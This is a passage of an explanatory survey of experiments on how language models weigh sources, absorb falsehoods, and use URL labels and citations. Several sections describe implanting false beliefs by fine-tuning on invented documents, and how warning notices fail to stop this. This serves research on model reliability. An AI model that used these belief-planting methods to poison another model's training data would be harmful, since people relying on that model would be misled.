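| Scientific reports against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspapers against scientific reports | 50.3% |
| Social media against novels | 50.2% |

A model with no preference would score 50%, so the advantage of newspapers over novels is real but modest. The novel's version won in more than a third of the tests. The advantage varied by type of fact, from 80.1% for birth dates to 55.0% for employers. Test sentences in the style of a novel gave nearly the same figure, 64.8%, so the preference did not come from a similarity between the newspaper text and the test sentences.

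Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media, and Pythia 6.9B chose the newspaper version 77.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, trained on Chinese versions of the biographies, chose it 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. When ten accounts of the same people each differed in content and style, the model most often favoured the more formal ones, including textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia.

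A simpler explanation than trust is that facts in newspapers may be easier to learn than facts in novels, because a newspaper states a birth date plainly while a novel surrounds it with description. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the model learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports even when nothing contradicted them.

Their own explanation is that a model learns which features of a text go with agreement with the rest of the corpus. If the facts in newspapers tend to match other texts and the facts in novels don't, then newspaper style becomes a sign that a text is worth learning from. To test this, they first used features that the model had no earlier reason to trust or distrust. Each biography began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, the training text also contained neutral biographies that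 supported one group's version or the other's. They then tested the model on different people, for whom the two groups disagreed and no neutral biographies supported either version.

When the neutral biographies were evenly split between the two groups, the model showed almost no preference. The more they supported one group, the more the model favoured that group on the test people. The same happened when the groups were volumes of a single newspaper, numbered below 1,000 in one group and above 1,000 in the other, so the model could learn to favour sources by a rule as well as by name. With nine neutral biographies on one side for every one on the other, the preference took about ten passes through the data to level off.

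Li and colleagues then applied the method to newspapers and novels. When both versions had equal support, the model's existing preference for newspapers disappeared. When support favoured the novels' version nine to one, the model came to prefer novels. This is good evidence against the idea that newspaper facts are merely easier to learn, because neither style had become easier or harder to read. It is weaker evidence about how the preference arose, because a few passes of fine-tuning may erase a preference that pretraining produced in some other way. The researchers did not have the computing power to test their explanation in pretraining.

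Because the people are fictional, neither version of a biography is true, and "reliable" in this experiment means only that other documents agree. Those documents were also reworded statements of the same five facts, so they resembled a group of lightly edited mirrors. A program that detects copying would flag such a group, but the model's preference for a version rose with the share of documents that supported it.

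### Truthfulness as a persona

Few sources on the web have enough text for a model to learn about each one separately. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group sources with shared features into clusters that the researchers call personas. A public health agency and a broadcaster, for example, may write about different subjects but share a formal style and agree on certain facts. A model that can tell which persona a text probably comes from can predict the rest of the text better, and can extend what it has learned about one truthful writer to others.

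One study tested Alpaca, an early assistant model from Stanford University, on the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. A probe that read the model's internal activity before it began to answer could predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

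Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on true answers to most of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. According to an automatic grader, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. The researchers conclude that the training shifted the model towards a truthful persona it already had.

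Some of the gain may come from the model learning to say no, since many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption. Human graders found a smaller rise, from 32% to 58%. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, although training on false answers still clearly reduced them.

A second experiment used arithmetic so that the researchers could control who was truthful about what. Each of four invented symbols had a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning of ⊕ is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful writer gives 5 for 3 ⊕ 2 and an untruthful one gives 1. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on equations from seven writers. In the training text, writers A, B and C used all four symbols, while D, E, F and G used only three.

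In one version, A and B were truthful about nearly everything and C about almost nothing. The model then predicted that G, who had been truthful about three symbols, would be truthful about the fourth. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about two symbols, with little overlap. The model predicted that G would give the false answer for the fourth symbol, because the writer most like G had been wrong about it.

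Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the first model's activity, regardless of who the writer was. The model seems to have worked out both answers and then chosen the one that suited the writer. If larger models do the same, post-training on true answers could change which answer a model gives without teaching it anything new, and the false answer would still be available.

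The persona explanation assumes that truthful writers have something recognisable in common. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* removes that assumption. Each example in its artificial training text makes two unrelated claims, which are either both correct or both random, and all the examples share the same style. A model that notices a mistake in the first claim can therefore avoid confidently predicting the correct ending of the second.

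If a share ρ of the examples is correct and the number of possible wrong answers is very large, the average saving on the second claim is:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Learning whether an example is correct provides 1 bit of information when half the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The rarer the errors, the less a model gains from spotting them. In the experiments, a higher share of correct examples delayed the point at which the model's internal activity separated true examples from false ones. With 99% correct, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training but took about 7,500 to show this separation. At 100%, the separation never appeared. A model trained on an encyclopedia with few errors would gain little from learning the signs of a bad article.

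The idea requires that falsehoods cluster in real text, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2% of the events were labelled "certainly false", and pairs of such events occurred in the same article twice as often as chance would predict. However, labels of this kind normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that "the talks did not take place" would count as containing a false event.

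The effect of false sentences on Llama 3 8B is more persuasive evidence. The correct ending of the next sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences.

### A larger model that ignored credentials

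Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested some of these ideas on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In *Believe It or Not*, they implanted false claims in the model, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents about each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used many of these claims in related tasks and defended them when challenged.

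The team then rewrote the documents to see whether apparent credibility mattered. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable fictional ones, and a third named none. The model absorbed the false fact about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday wording reduced belief somewhat on certain tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Making the documents agree with the invented story and state it more directly increased belief the most. Leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]" reduced belief relatively little.

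This result may not contradict the earlier findings, because the experiments tested different things. Krasheninnikov's and Li's teams had models learn from sources with different track records or from conflicting accounts. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every author gave the same account, and only the model's existing knowledge contradicted it. With tens of thousands of documents in agreement, a famous name may also have had little further effect. Still, the result suggests that models don't necessarily give weight to credentials just because people do, and that they can come to accept a consistent, often repeated claim without them.

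### From invented sources to encyclopedias

An article usually reaches a training corpus without its web address, so a model may have to infer the source from the article's style. The preference for Wikipedia's style is useful when the article is reliable, but it would also lead the model to favour claims from Grokipedia or the captured Croatian edition of Wikipedia.

Uneven encyclopedia coverage makes this worse. Berglund's and Krasheninnikov's teams made each source equally reliable on every subject. In the arithmetic experiment, reliability varied by subject, and the model's guesses about an unfamiliar subject became erratic. A model might still learn that an encyclopedia is sound on chemistry and weak on border disputes if the corpus holds enough other text on both subjects. For an obscure massacre or a minor politician, the corpus may hold nothing else to compare the article with, so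 the model would have to rely on the encyclopedia's general record.

Repetition could easily outweigh an effect of this size. Li and colleagues gave both sides equal numbers of biographies, so 63.9% measures the effect of formal style when everything else is balanced. In a real corpus, outdated mirrors may outnumber the current article and share its style. The fine-tuned models also went through their small data sets many times (20 in the first stage of Krasheninnikov's experiment), while a developer might train on Wikipedia three or six times. Pretraining compensates with far more examples of each kind of source, but nobody knows how the two differences balance out.

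In all of these experiments, a source gained trust by agreeing with other text. As in truth discovery, agreement indicates reliability only if the other text is mostly right and its errors are independent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that training would not filter out a coherent set of falsehoods.

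## Labelling training documents with their source

Developers know the web address of nearly every page they collect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, point out that they normally discard it before training, along with the author and the date. The model then has to guess a passage's source from its words. *Steerable by Design* (2026) writes this guess as a weighted average, for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit:

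p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far), summed over the sources

Suppose a text begins "Homeopathy is a", and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 that it comes from Wikipedia and 0.3 that it comes from a Reddit forum for enthusiasts. If the next word is "pseudoscientific" with probability 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.1 on the forum, the model predicts that word with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. A few chatty sentences at the start might lower the probability of Wikipedia to 0.2, and the prediction would drop to 0.24. With a source label, such as a web address at the top of the document, the model doesn't have to guess the source. If the label names Wikipedia, the prediction is 0.8 whatever the style of the opening.

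Without a label, a model can't tell an old mirror from the original, because both read like Wikipedia.

### Storage capacity and junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested how a label affects what a model can store. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. They estimated that models trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits of this information per weight, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight.

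The researchers then diluted the text, so that one-eighth of it was "useful" and seven-eighths was "junk". The junk consisted of the same kind of biographies, but of 100 million different people, so most of these people would appear in training once or never. Each useful fact still appeared at least 100 times, which made training at least eight times as long.

| Rest of the training text | Label on useful text | Encounters with each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 encounters and no junk |
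|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | No | 100 | 20 times lower |
| Junk | No | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Junk | No | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| Junk | Yes | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Junk | Yes | 300 | Same |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | No | 100 | Same |

At these ratios, a model with 100 million weights could store about two million biographies without junk, 100,000 with junk, and a million with junk if each useful passage began with a label. The label was a single special token. Nothing in the training marked it as a sign of quality, so the model had to learn that the text after it was worth storing.

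The useful facts and the junk were both randomly invented and written in the same kinds of sentences. They differed only in how often they recurred. By this standard, a hoax on a hundred websites would count as useful and a correct article that appears once as junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and they expect a model would learn which domains are rich in knowledge if every document carried its domain name. That might well help a model remember what Wikipedia says, but it would presumably help it remember Wikipedia's errors too. The experiment's facts never conflicted, so the model never had to choose which source to believe.

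### Web addresses in real training text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web pages labelled with their addresses. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" came before each document. The model could use this line but did not have to predict it. For the last 10%, the researchers removed the addresses so that the model would also work without them. A model trained without this last stage, with addresses throughout, averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when given no addresses, compared with 55.7% for a model that never saw addresses in training.

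A model with 1.6 billion weights trained with both stages averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so adding the addresses cut the data needed by a third. Models with 600 million to 8 billion weights also improved. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment, though they argue that the results would vary little between runs.

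The gain did not depend on what the addresses meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a fixed random string, the average was still 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. A label that shows which documents belong together seems to be enough. This may be because the model learns which groups are worth more attention, or because it organises the material better without learning anything about each group's quality. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

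Addresses in the prompt had a separate effect, and here their wording probably did matter. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the model's text less toxic. But invented addresses such as "www.factquizmaster.com" improved results too, even though a site that doesn't exist has no record of accuracy. The model was probably imitating a quiz site. Its weights were the same in every case, so it could already produce the better answers without further training.

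### Which labels help

Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of label by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Full web addresses sped up training, so that a model given them needed only 60 billion tokens to score as well on nine tests as a model trained without labels. Quality scores and labels for topic and format brought no clear gain, and adding them to the address cancelled its benefit. Gao and colleagues' two-stage method did no better than ordinary training in these experiments. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in the data, the models or the testing software may explain this.

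*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, found that the earlier quality and topic labels had not helped because they were too coarse. The original quality scores had only three values, because the corpus had already excluded pages with low scores. Finer scores and more specific topic labels did help. This would explain why quality labels had seemed useless even though a random string in place of an address worked.

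| Label before each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, fine scale | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |
| Only "https://" | 46.6% |
| Only the domain, such as en.wikipedia.org | 47.2% |
| Only the rest of the address, such as /wiki/Metadata | 46.9% |
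| Full address | 47.7% |

The domain, the part of the address that identifies the source, produced about half of the gain on its own. The rest of an address often gives the page's subject, so a model can predict some of the coming words by copying them from the address. *Beyond URLs* attributes the faster fall in prediction error to this copying. "Quality" means a program's estimate of how educational a page is, so a well-written lesson full of errors could score highly.

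Some evidence suggests that web addresses help a model recognise kinds of source. Probes of the models' internal activity identified a page's quality score and a newspaper article's author more accurately when training had included addresses. A model must recognise sources before it can trust some more than others, but it can recognise an author without believing or doubting what the author writes.

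Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026, *MAPLE*) found that labels helped models choose between competing answers. They trained models on news articles with or without the address, country and continent at the top. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. They asked each question about two countries, naming one per prompt. A model with 3 billion weights shifted toward the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs when trained with labels and 21.4% when trained without them. For models with 1 billion weights, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

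Both answers in such a pair are true, each in its own country. On a question like who owns the Liancourt Rocks, the same skill would let a model give the Korean account under a Korean label and the Japanese account under a Japanese one, without judging whether either is correct.

At least one developer has used labels at full scale. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun put the content type, language, domain and source before each training document for a model with 196 billion weights. The report cites earlier research as the reason, but its description of the labels includes no comparison with an unlabelled model.

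### How labels can hurt short prompts

Fan and colleagues found that the benefit of addresses depended on the length of the prompt. When five worked examples came before each question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. With no examples, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) use an artificial language to offer an explanation in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. A program builds each sentence in five steps and chooses between two sets of rules at each step, which gives 32 possible grammars. The grammar stands in for the source. The researchers trained some models with labels that named three or all five of the choices, but hid the labels on half of the sentences. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, without labels, and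 counted how often it produced a sentence that the language allows.

| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

After five symbols, probes of the models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar no better than chance. Probes of the model trained without labels did much better. A model that often gets the source from a label has less need to learn to infer it from a few words. After 50 or 100 symbols, most of the difference disappeared.

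The collapse to 0% is probably specific to this small, rigid language, since nothing like it occurred in the experiments on web pages. But a milder form of the same weakness would matter for contested topics. People usually ask chatbots short questions without a web address. Other sites also quote single sentences from Wikipedia, and a model that relies on labels might be worse at recognising where they come from.

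### Naming the document behind a fact

Addresses at the top of a document help a model predict the text below, but they don't teach it to report where it learned something. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document a code made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents, then taught it to answer questions about half of them and give the document's code after each answer. They tested it on questions about the other half.

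The model's ability to name the right document depended on where the code appeared. When the code appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model answered questions but could rarely name the right document. With the code at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. When the code followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document in 47.3% of the cases where its answer was correct. This fell to 39.8% with random eight-digit codes. The model could also name the right document with one code at the end if it first recited the rest of the document.

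Repeating the code added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The model also needed several versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that developers could limit these problems by labelling only sources they already know to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. Developers would then have to judge reliability themselves.

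Real documents are harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, with each document's title as its code. One method added the title to the end of each passage. Another also trained the model on machine-written questions and answers. Some asked what a named document contains, and others required the model to cite documents for its claims. The table gives the share of citations that were correct for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

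| Documents | Qwen, no titles added | Qwen, title at the end | Qwen, with questions and answers | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

Qwen did fairly well on Wikipedia before any special training, partly because Wikipedia's titles are usually the names of things. A model that answers a question about Franz Liszt can guess that the article is called "Franz Liszt". GPT-4.1 gave far more correct answers than Qwen, but its citations were no better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because a language model made up titles for web pages that lacked good ones, and only Qwen's software restricted its citations to existing titles. GPT-4.1 is also an old model.

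Repeating the documents made the model better at recognising them but no better at citing them. In a test on the invented documents alone, extra repetition let the model name 75% of the documents when given their full text, up from 27%, but its accuracy at naming the document behind its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Training with questions and answers raised the two figures to 95% and 54%. About 40% of citations were correct even when a document's title gave little clue to its contents, so the model was not only guessing from titles.

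On the Wikipedia and web questions, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim, even if the model had learned the fact elsewhere. A model could learn a date from a mirror and be marked correct for citing the Wikipedia article that also gives it. The researchers also merged near-identical documents under a single title. This removed most such cases from the test, but merging duplicates across the whole web would be much harder.

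### Faster learning or better trust

So far, there is evidence only that source labels speed up learning. To show that they also improve a model's judgement of which sources to trust, an experiment would need labelled sources that contradict each other and differ in how often they are right. The model would then have to favour the more reliable source on new questions, without a label in the prompt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work with random reliability tags meets most of these conditions, but none of the studies of real web addresses included such a test. Khalifa and colleagues avoided contradictions between sources by putting each fact in only one document.

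Gao and colleagues also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Adding web addresses to the training documents raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. But ordinary training also reached 37.8% when the model was given 50% more text or a better selection of pages. The remaining difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance, because the test has only about 800 questions and there was one run of each model. The addresses may have helped on this test in the same way that more training would.

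Labels could still help a model learn which sources to trust. If every page in the corpus were labelled with its address, a model with enough independent text to compare could learn that one old mirror is often wrong. A domain name alone would give articles on the periodic table and a border dispute the same label, whereas a full address at least includes the article's title. The label would also need a date for the model to distinguish the 2005 and 2020 versions of the homeopathy article, which have the same address.

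## Consistent errors and warnings that training ignores

An encyclopedia can contain scattered mistakes, such as a year that is off by one, or it can repeat the same false account across many articles, as the captured Croatian Wikipedia did. In coherent errors like the Croatian ones, one consistent rule produces the false statements, so they agree with each other. A reader who checks whether claims agree will therefore catch scattered errors more easily than coherent ones. Experiments on small language models suggest that next-word training has the same weakness. Other experiments found that models can absorb a false claim even from documents that openly warn about it.

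### Random and coherent errors

Konstantin Krestnikov compared random and consistent errors by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. In the latest version of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, each of the main corpora has 5,000 problems, and every problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, for example that a(b + c) equals ab + c, which turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5 instead of 6x + 15. Right and wrong solutions have the same format and appear equally often, so neither format nor frequency can explain why a model would favour the right ones.

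The paper measures this preference as the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. A model that has learned only how often solutions are right gives the correct solution 50% of the probability, which is the frequency-matching baseline, and divides the rest among the wrong ones. Only a share above 50% indicates that the model prefers the correct solution.

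The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers. A model that merely matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison.

| Weights in the model | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, coherent error |
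|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models was nine points above the baseline when errors were random, and the result from a separately built corpus was nearly the same, at 59.4%. The same model favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of one-to-one comparisons, but that figure exaggerates its advantage about fourfold. No model favoured the correct solution when the error was coherent. The shares just below 50% arise because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. The largest model's share was 49.3% on problems whose solutions had equal length.

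Smaller models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so their low figures don't mean that they preferred random errors. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, the smallest model still assigned only 64.1% probability to the correct solution, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

The pattern continued in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. The correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% against random errors and close to 50% against a coherent one. In another corpus for these models, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which error the wrong solution contained, so the errors looked varied but a model could learn to predict them. The correct solution's share then fell to about 44%. It was still roughly twice as probable as the specific error the digit determined, so the models did not prefer that error. The low share may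 partly reflect weaker arithmetic.

These results suggest that training discounts errors the model can't predict, but there is at least one exception. When a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

The kind of error also affected the answers models wrote themselves. The largest of the original models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones.

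### Outnumbered truths and altered Wikipedia text

A model's preference for coherent errors grows quickly once they are in the majority. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of one-to-one comparisons. This rose to 90% when 80% of the solutions followed the rule. One-to-one comparisons are fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors did much less damage. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the corpus.

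By the same logic, ten mirror sites that repeat one outdated date could mislead a model more than ten sites that each give a different wrong date.

Krestnikov also ran a test on 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. One version of the test replaced each name, place or date with a random one of the same type. The other applied the same replacement everywhere, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal mixtures of original and altered paragraphs were tested on new pairs of the two. With consistent replacements, they favoured the original paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time, so they had no preference for the true version.

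With random replacements, the models favoured the original about 70% of the time, but this result is almost uninformative. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items and a vast number of possible false versions, so a model that only matched frequencies would have favoured the original in nearly every comparison. The result for consistent replacements is more useful, though the altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average and too few pairs had equal length to correct for this properly.

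The paper's first version made three stronger claims, which its author has since withdrawn. The first was that a model's preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false alternative. The main evidence came from corpora with several false rules, one of which was picked at random for each problem. Moving from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's wins from 47% to 79% of comparisons. But its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule only split the probability of being wrong between two answers. The second claim was that coherent errors do better than the truth, but this was an effect of their shorter length. The third was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors. The "compression" in the title refers to the idea behind the first claim, that a model favours whichever system of answers takes less information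 to store. In the current version, this idea is motivation rather than a tested mechanism.

### Repeating a falsehood to a model that knows better

Krestnikov trained models on the true and false versions together from the start. But a model may have already learned a fact when developers update it on newer text that repeats a falsehood. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this by further training Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on true and false versions of 52 basic facts, such as whether hockey players hit a puck or a ball. The versions appeared in several styles, including encyclopedia articles, news and social media posts.

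| Share of the new text that was false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

With an even mixture, the false version appeared in fewer than a third of answers, probably because the models' earlier knowledge still influenced their answers. As the falsehoods became more common, they displaced correct answers, while the share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. A model could keep giving the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switch abruptly to the false one.

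The new text contained only these facts, which would make up a far smaller share of an ordinary update. The training also made the models much worse at an unrelated test of common sense, which suggests it damaged more than their knowledge of the 52 facts. Still, the 10% condition is encouraging, because a falsehood had little effect when the rest of the text usually contradicted it.

### Measuring how deeply a model believes a claim

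A model that gives a false answer to a direct question may only be repeating a document, so Slocum and colleagues tested what they call belief depth in their fine-tuned models. The examples below use the false baking temperature of 450°F instead of the correct 350°F.

| What the researchers did | Example or purpose |
|---|---|
| Set a practical task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Asked about a consequence | Describe temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries |
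| Asked for a rough calculation | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment |
| Warned the model | Tell it that it has just learned something false and should use common sense |
| Asked for a critique | Find the errors in a text that makes the claim |
| Held a debate | Have another model argue against the claim over four turns |
| Examined internal activity | See whether the model represents the claim as it represents true statements |

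The 24 claims varied in plausibility. The most plausible were about recent events, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

The plausible claims held up well on these tests. The fine-tuned models gave the false answers even in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer made little difference, and it reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Models given the claim only in their prompt also used it in related tasks, but usually dropped it when told to examine their beliefs.

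The least plausible claims were less stable. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

An ordinary truth probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the implanted claims but missed the most plausible ones. The stricter probe may have responded to quirks of the invented documents, which used words such as "surprising" more often than normal web pages, so detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

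*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model with an implanted belief may still be playing a role, or may express the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple role-play. An ordinary model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but gave way when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The fine-tuned models mostly did not give way. The gravity example suggests that dependence on context is the more serious concern.

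### Warnings at the top of a document

The same team then tested whether a warning would prevent the belief from forming. They put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice listed which statements were untrue. Another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

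None of these notices had much effect, except on claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The models believed more plausible claims about as strongly as they did without a warning. They could understand the notices, since a model easily identified one of the documents as false when researchers showed it the document and asked whether it was trustworthy. But the models did not use the warnings to limit what they learned from the documents.

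Mayne and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Negation Neglect*. Training on documents that flagged a claim as false raised belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% for documents without the flags. Negation worked better when it was in the same sentence as the claim.

Next-word training probably explains this. Suppose a document begins with a warning and later states that "bakers bake cakes at 450°F". Training makes "450" more probable after "bake cakes at", but the model could learn to predict it only in documents with a warning or in all documents. Both changes lower the loss on this document equally, and if no other text in the training set gives the right temperature, nothing penalises the broader change. If the sentence instead reads "bakers do not bake cakes at 450°F but at 350°F", the model learns to predict 450 after "do not bake cakes at" and 350 as the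 temperature that bakers use, so the denial is part of the statement it learns.

By this reasoning, a distant warning should work better when other documents state the truth without a warning, because the model can then predict both kinds of document only by using the warning. The models in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments learned what the reliability tags meant from contradictions of this sort.

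One instruction did prevent the model from believing false claims. Slocum and colleagues turned the training documents into chats, each of which began by telling the model that a set of facts was false and that it must pretend they were true. After this training, the model did not believe the claims when the instruction was absent. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claims as part of the role of a pretending assistant, so its ordinary answers were unaffected. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document. Encyclopedia articles contain no such instruction, so this exception offers little help with them.

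### Wording and later corrections

Facebook users falsely wrote that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen 3.5 model on either the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, with three runs for each. They then asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

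Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so checking only for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to see which part of the posts taught the model the false story. After training on passages that mentioned "arrests for arson", the model repeated the story in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. It never repeated the story after training on passages that described people as charged over deliberately lit fires, whichever number they contained. These results come from one claim and one model, but they fit the idea that a model learns the relationship a sentence expresses,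 so a correction has to change that sentence.

A model corrected after learning a falsehood can also favour the truth in a direct comparison but fail to use it in another task. In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. The corrected models favoured the true capital over the false one at least 96.4% of the time. They then answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. This led to the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had the same additional training but had never learned the false capitals reached 88.4%.

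The model's yes-or-no answers had become close to random, as if it could recall the capital but no longer use it. Only 25 of 825 games ended with the planted city, so the false capitals were not usually the cause of the wrong choices. This severe failure occurred when false statements had entirely replaced the true ones in the training text. When the text contained both, which is closer to what is on the web, the corrected model still chose correctly 82.7% of the time. Further training on unrelated text did not fix the false answers. In one test, it raised the number of answers that began with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

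High belief rates also warrant caution because they can depend heavily on the form of the question. Before any correction, eight models chose the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but their answers in the game led to it only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time.

### Where rival facts sit inside a model

If a model learns two answers to one question, it may keep both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for both answers inside four small models. They fine-tuned each model on short Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended. A comparison model saw only one version.

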